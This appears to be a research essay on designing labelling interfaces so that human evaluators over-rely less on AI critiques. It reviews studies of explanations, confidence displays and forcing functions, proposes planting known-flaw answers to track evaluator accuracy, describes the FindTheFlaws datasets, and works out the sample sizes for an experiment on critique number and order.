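People often accept AI advice because checking it is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this account in five experiments with 731 people in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. People have no reason to check an explanation if checking it takes as much work as doing the original task. This could be why many earlier studies found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance.

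Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its supposed path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could see the mistake. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

- **Difficulty of the task.** The mazes were grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Highlighting the AI's path made no clear difference to over-reliance in the two smaller sizes but reduced it in the largest, where solving the maze alone took the most effort.
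- **Difficulty of the explanation.** Some people saw the same path as a list of directions beside the maze ("left, up, right, up"). They over-relied more than people who saw it highlighted, and about as much as people who saw no explanation.
- **Visibility of the mistake.** In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to 0%, although only 15 people saw this version.
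- **Payment.** People over-relied less when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.
- **Value of the explanation.** People could give up some of their pay to see the AI's path. They gave up more for highlighted paths than for written directions, and more in medium mazes than in easy ones.

The payment experiment also tested highlighted paths against no explanation, so the effects of highlighting and higher pay can be roughly compared. On the researchers' statistical scale, highlighting reduced over-reliance by 2.47 (95% interval 1.72 to 3.36), while raising the bonus fiftyfold reduced it by 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46). If this carries over to critiques, a developer would reduce over-reliance more by making objections easier to check than by paying evaluators more for accuracy.

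In a labelling interface, a critique should quote the disputed words and link to them in the answer. If the critique says that the answer contradicts a source, the interface should show the relevant passage from the source next to the quotation. If the critique only says something like "the third argument misreads the report", the evaluator has to find both passages before they can start checking.

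Highlighting only helps if it marks the right text. One of the forcing functions tested by Ashktorab and colleagues highlighted the sentences in the reference document most similar in meaning to the AI's reply. One participant complained that in nearly all cases the highlighting missed the part that contained the answer. Critiques about omissions are even harder to display, because the reply has no words to highlight. The interface can at best quote what the reply left out.

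In the maze experiments, the AI's explanation always revealed its mistake, because the path visibly crossed a wall. But a spurious critique can quote a real sentence accurately and draw a wrong conclusion from it, and the quotation then makes the critique look better supported. Quotations should help most with factual errors and invented quotes, and least with disputes about reasoning or importance.

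### Showing or hiding confidence

A confidence score could help evaluators decide which critiques to check carefully, but only if it reliably predicts whether a critique is valid. In the meals experiment, telling people when the AI was unsure did not significantly affect how well they did. Ranking critiques by confidence reveals much of the same information as the scores, so hiding the scores achieves little if the list is still ranked by them.

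Telling evaluators how often the critic is wrong overall may be more useful. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, compared two ways of presenting the same information about an AI in a medical task. Emphasising the AI's risk of error limited its bad influence more than emphasising its accuracy did. An interface could therefore display "about 3 in 10 of these objections are wrong" instead of "about 7 in 10 are right". The figure has to come from recent checks on the same kind of answer, because the share of valid critiques falls as answers improve. A warning may also make evaluators reject more valid critiques, so tests need to measure both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected critiques.

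### Forms, requests and verdicts

Filling in the form with the critic's objections saves typing, but evaluators who aren't paying attention will be recorded as agreeing. In the New York labelling experiment, suggestions shown as plain text swayed people almost as strongly as pre-filled answers, so blank fields alone probably would not help much. A reasonable compromise is to leave the form blank and put a copy button beside each critique, as Saunders and colleagues did, so that evaluators have to act to accept an objection but don't have to retype it.

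Showing critiques only on request should protect evaluators who have already reached a sound judgment. In the meals experiment, showing advice on request worked about as well as the other forcing functions. But most people offered second opinions on film reviews never pressed the button to see them, so a critic meant to find overlooked flaws should not depend on requests alone. The interface could hold critiques back until the evaluator enters a rating, then show the most serious one automatically and offer the rest on request.

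Requiring evaluators to give a verdict on each critique stops them from responding only to the number of critiques. Accept and reject buttons alone are probably not enough. In the experiment with student proposals, having to write reasons halved the share of students who accepted every suggestion.

The question an interface asks can also affect how much evaluators over-rely on the AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plan for a piece of writing before judging the resulting draft. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both questions seemed no better and possibly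 worse. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, so a designer should not choose between prompts by asking evaluators which they like.

For critiques, the more successful question would be something like "What must be true for this objection to be right?" If each reply takes 20 seconds, replying to eight critiques adds nearly three minutes to the evaluation of an answer. Requiring a reply only when evaluators accept a critique would save time, but it would make rejection easier and so encourage them to reject valid critiques. Asking about a random selection of critiques, whether accepted or rejected, would be fairer.

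The buttons should also include "unsure", but designers should expect people to underuse it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports one experiment in which AI advice reduced the share of "I don't know" responses by about 30 percentage points, and raising the stakes did not significantly change this. People who had seen the advice also gave fewer correct answers. A low number of "unsure" verdicts therefore does not prove that evaluators understood the critiques.

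### Why overall accuracy is not enough

A new display can raise accuracy without helping anyone tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. From the first version to the fourth, each extra percentage point of right advice that people followed came with 0.88 points less overriding of wrong advice. That is close to what would happen if people simply agreed with the AI more often. Overall accuracy still rises, by

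0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.53 points

for each extra point of right advice followed. If the same AI were right only 40% of the time, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy by about 0.13 points (0.40 × 1 − 0.60 × 0.88). Anyone testing a display needs to report the two kinds of error separately, or the result will depend on how good the critic happened to be that month.

How often evaluators agree with the critic is no better as a measure, because some of them would have reached the same conclusion alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two alternatives that use a first judgment. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. For ratings on a scale, the weight of advice is

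(final rating − first rating) / (AI's rating − first rating)

If an evaluator first rates an answer 6 out of 7, the critic would rate it 3, and the evaluator's final rating is 5, the weight is (5 − 6) / (3 − 6), or one third. Both measures show how much evaluators move towards the critic, but a developer also needs answers of known quality to tell whether they were right to move.

### Planting test items in a live system

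A developer can mix such answers into the ordinary workload without marking them. Each combination of answer and critiques tests something different:

| Planted answer | Critiques shown | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Only spurious ones | How often the critic causes false alarms |
| Sound | None | How harsh evaluators are without the critic |
| Flawed | Valid ones | How often evaluators accept a good objection |
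| Flawed | None | Whether evaluators still search for flaws themselves |
| Flawed | Only spurious ones | Whether they look beyond a misleading list |

Airport security uses a similar method. Software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of some bags, then notifies the screener that the weapon was not real. Real weapons are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no practice finding them, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Planted answers might keep evaluators alert for the same reason, especially once most real answers are sound. This benefit is only plausible for critiques, but planted answers are useful for measurement even without it.

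Planted answers change how often evaluators expect to see flaws. Suppose 5% of ordinary answers are flawed and 10 of every 100 answers are planted. If all ten are flawed, the overall share of flawed answers rises to 14.5%, and evaluators who notice may judge every answer more harshly. If half are sound, the share rises to only 9.5%. Evaluators should know that some answers are tests, even though they can't tell which. The developer also has to keep planted answers out of the training data and pay for the time evaluators spend on them.

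The main benefit is that a developer can follow hits and false alarms over time on material of constant difficulty. The reviewers of AI-written code who approved more changes with experience may have become careless, or the code may have improved. Planted answers would have distinguished the two. Here are two hypothetical changes over six months:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
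| Month 1 | 75% | 15% | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Month 6, more lenient | 60% | 7% | 1.73 | 0.61 |
| Month 6, less attentive | 60% | 15% | 1.29 | 0.39 |

If evaluators miss more flaws but still tell flawed answers from sound ones as well as before, clearer grading instructions may be enough. If they have become worse at telling them apart, the developer should look at workload, the critic's false alarms and the length of the critique lists. The developer should also track how often evaluators accept live critiques, but a fall in that rate means little unless acceptance of planted valid critiques falls too.

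A few planted items a week are too few to measure one person's error rate precisely. If each evaluator sees five sound answers with spurious critiques a week and wrongly fails 20% of them on average, the standard error of the weekly estimate is about 18 percentage points for one evaluator and about 2.5 points for a team of 50. Weekly team figures are therefore useful for comparing interfaces, but judging an individual takes months of data.

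### Data sets with known flaws

Planted answers require someone to know what is wrong with them, and expert labels are expensive. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, released five collections of long answers for research on scalable oversight. Experts checked that the sound answers were correct and, for most of the flawed ones, recorded where or what the error was. The counts below include only the items they marked as reliable:

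| Collection | Items | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 222 | Model answers to medical questions selected to cause errors |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 382 | Step-by-step answers to hard science questions, with flawed versions written by experts |
| Modified TheoremQA | 190 | Sound and flawed model solutions to mathematical problems |
| Python650 | 1,266 | Arguments for and against proposed programs |
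| CELS | 372 | Model answers on law, surgery and Lojban, marked sentence by sentence |

Most earlier work on oversight checked only whether people or models reached the right verdict. When the error is known, researchers can also test whether an evaluator who rejects an answer has found the real problem. The Python collection is particularly useful for this because some of its arguments correctly conclude that a program is wrong but blame the wrong error. An evaluator who accepts such an argument gives the right grade for a bad reason, and researchers who recorded only grades would count that as a success.

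These collections have limits as a source of planted items. They are public, so evaluators may find the answers online and newer critics may have trained on them. Their flaws are serious enough to lead to a wrong conclusion, unlike many weaknesses in an essay or summary. Most items also need specialist knowledge. A developer could use the collections to compare interfaces in a trial, then write private items that resemble the daily workload for long-term monitoring.

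### The missing experiment

No published experiment has varied the number of AI critiques, their order and the share that are spurious, on both flawed and sound answers. To run one, researchers could randomly assign each evaluator to see zero, one, three or eight critiques on every answer. Each evaluator would judge 20 flawed and 20 sound answers in mixed order, name any flaws and give a verdict on each critique. Keeping evaluators in the same group throughout would let the researchers see whether attention falls as false alarms accumulate.

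A sound answer has no serious flaws, so every critique of it is spurious or a nitpick, and the share of valid critiques can vary only on flawed answers. About a third of the critiques of flawed answers could be spurious for half the evaluators in each group, and about two thirds for the other half. In a list of eight, that means three or five spurious critiques. Each flawed answer then needs at least five separate flaws, or the valid critiques will repeat one another. Evaluators who see only one critique would get a spurious one on about a third or two thirds of the flawed answers, depending on which half they are in.

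To test whether the order of critiques affects judgments, researchers would split the evaluators who see three or eight critiques into two halves. One half would see the most convincing critiques first, and the other half would see the same critiques in reverse order. The lists for sound and flawed answers must be equally long, so that evaluators can't use length to guess which answers are flawed. Every group should judge the same answers, and there should be many of them, since an effect found on a few answers may not hold for others.

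The competing views imply different results. If long lists help, sensitivity (d′) should keep rising from three critiques to eight, even when two thirds are spurious. If spurious critiques are the main problem, d′ should peak at one or three critiques in the condition with more spurious ones, and fall over the session. If critiques only make evaluators harsher, hits and false alarms should rise together while d′ stays about the same. Another group could see the quotations from the critiques without the objections, to test whether evidence works better alone.

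### How many people it would take

The number of judgments depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose accuracy is 70% in one group (p₁) and 75% in another (p₂). With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Filling in the rest gives

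n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,250 judgments per group

This formula assumes that all judgments are independent, but judgments by the same person tend to resemble one another. If each person makes m judgments with a correlation of r, the number must be multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)r

With 40 judgments per person, even a small correlation has a large effect:

| Correlation within a person | Judgments per group | People per group |
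|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,250 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 3,688 | 93 |
| 0.10 | 6,125 | 154 |

Adding people is more efficient than asking each person for more judgments. If the correlation between judgments by the same person is 0.05, a group needs about 1,810 judgments when each person makes 10, compared with 3,688 when each makes about 40. But the shorter sessions require 182 people instead of 93, and they are too short to show fatigue.

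At a correlation of 0.05, the four main groups need 372 people in total. At three minutes per answer, each person works for two hours, for a total of 744 hours. The same people would be enough to test the effect of order, because 186 of them see lists of three or eight critiques, and half of those see each order. It would take several times as many people to test whether order matters more in long lists than in short ones, or to detect differences smaller than five points. Comparing every pair of groups requires a stricter significance level and therefore somewhat larger groups.

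Accuracy alone would hide a change in harshness, so the researchers should check that they have enough sound answers to measure false alarms. Detecting a rise in the false-alarm rate from 10% to 15% takes about 680 independent judgments of sound answers per group. An experiment planned around accuracy, with 1,250 judgments per group, would have only 625 of sound answers if half the answers were sound. That is slightly too few to detect this rise in false alarms, the error that long lists seem most likely to cause.
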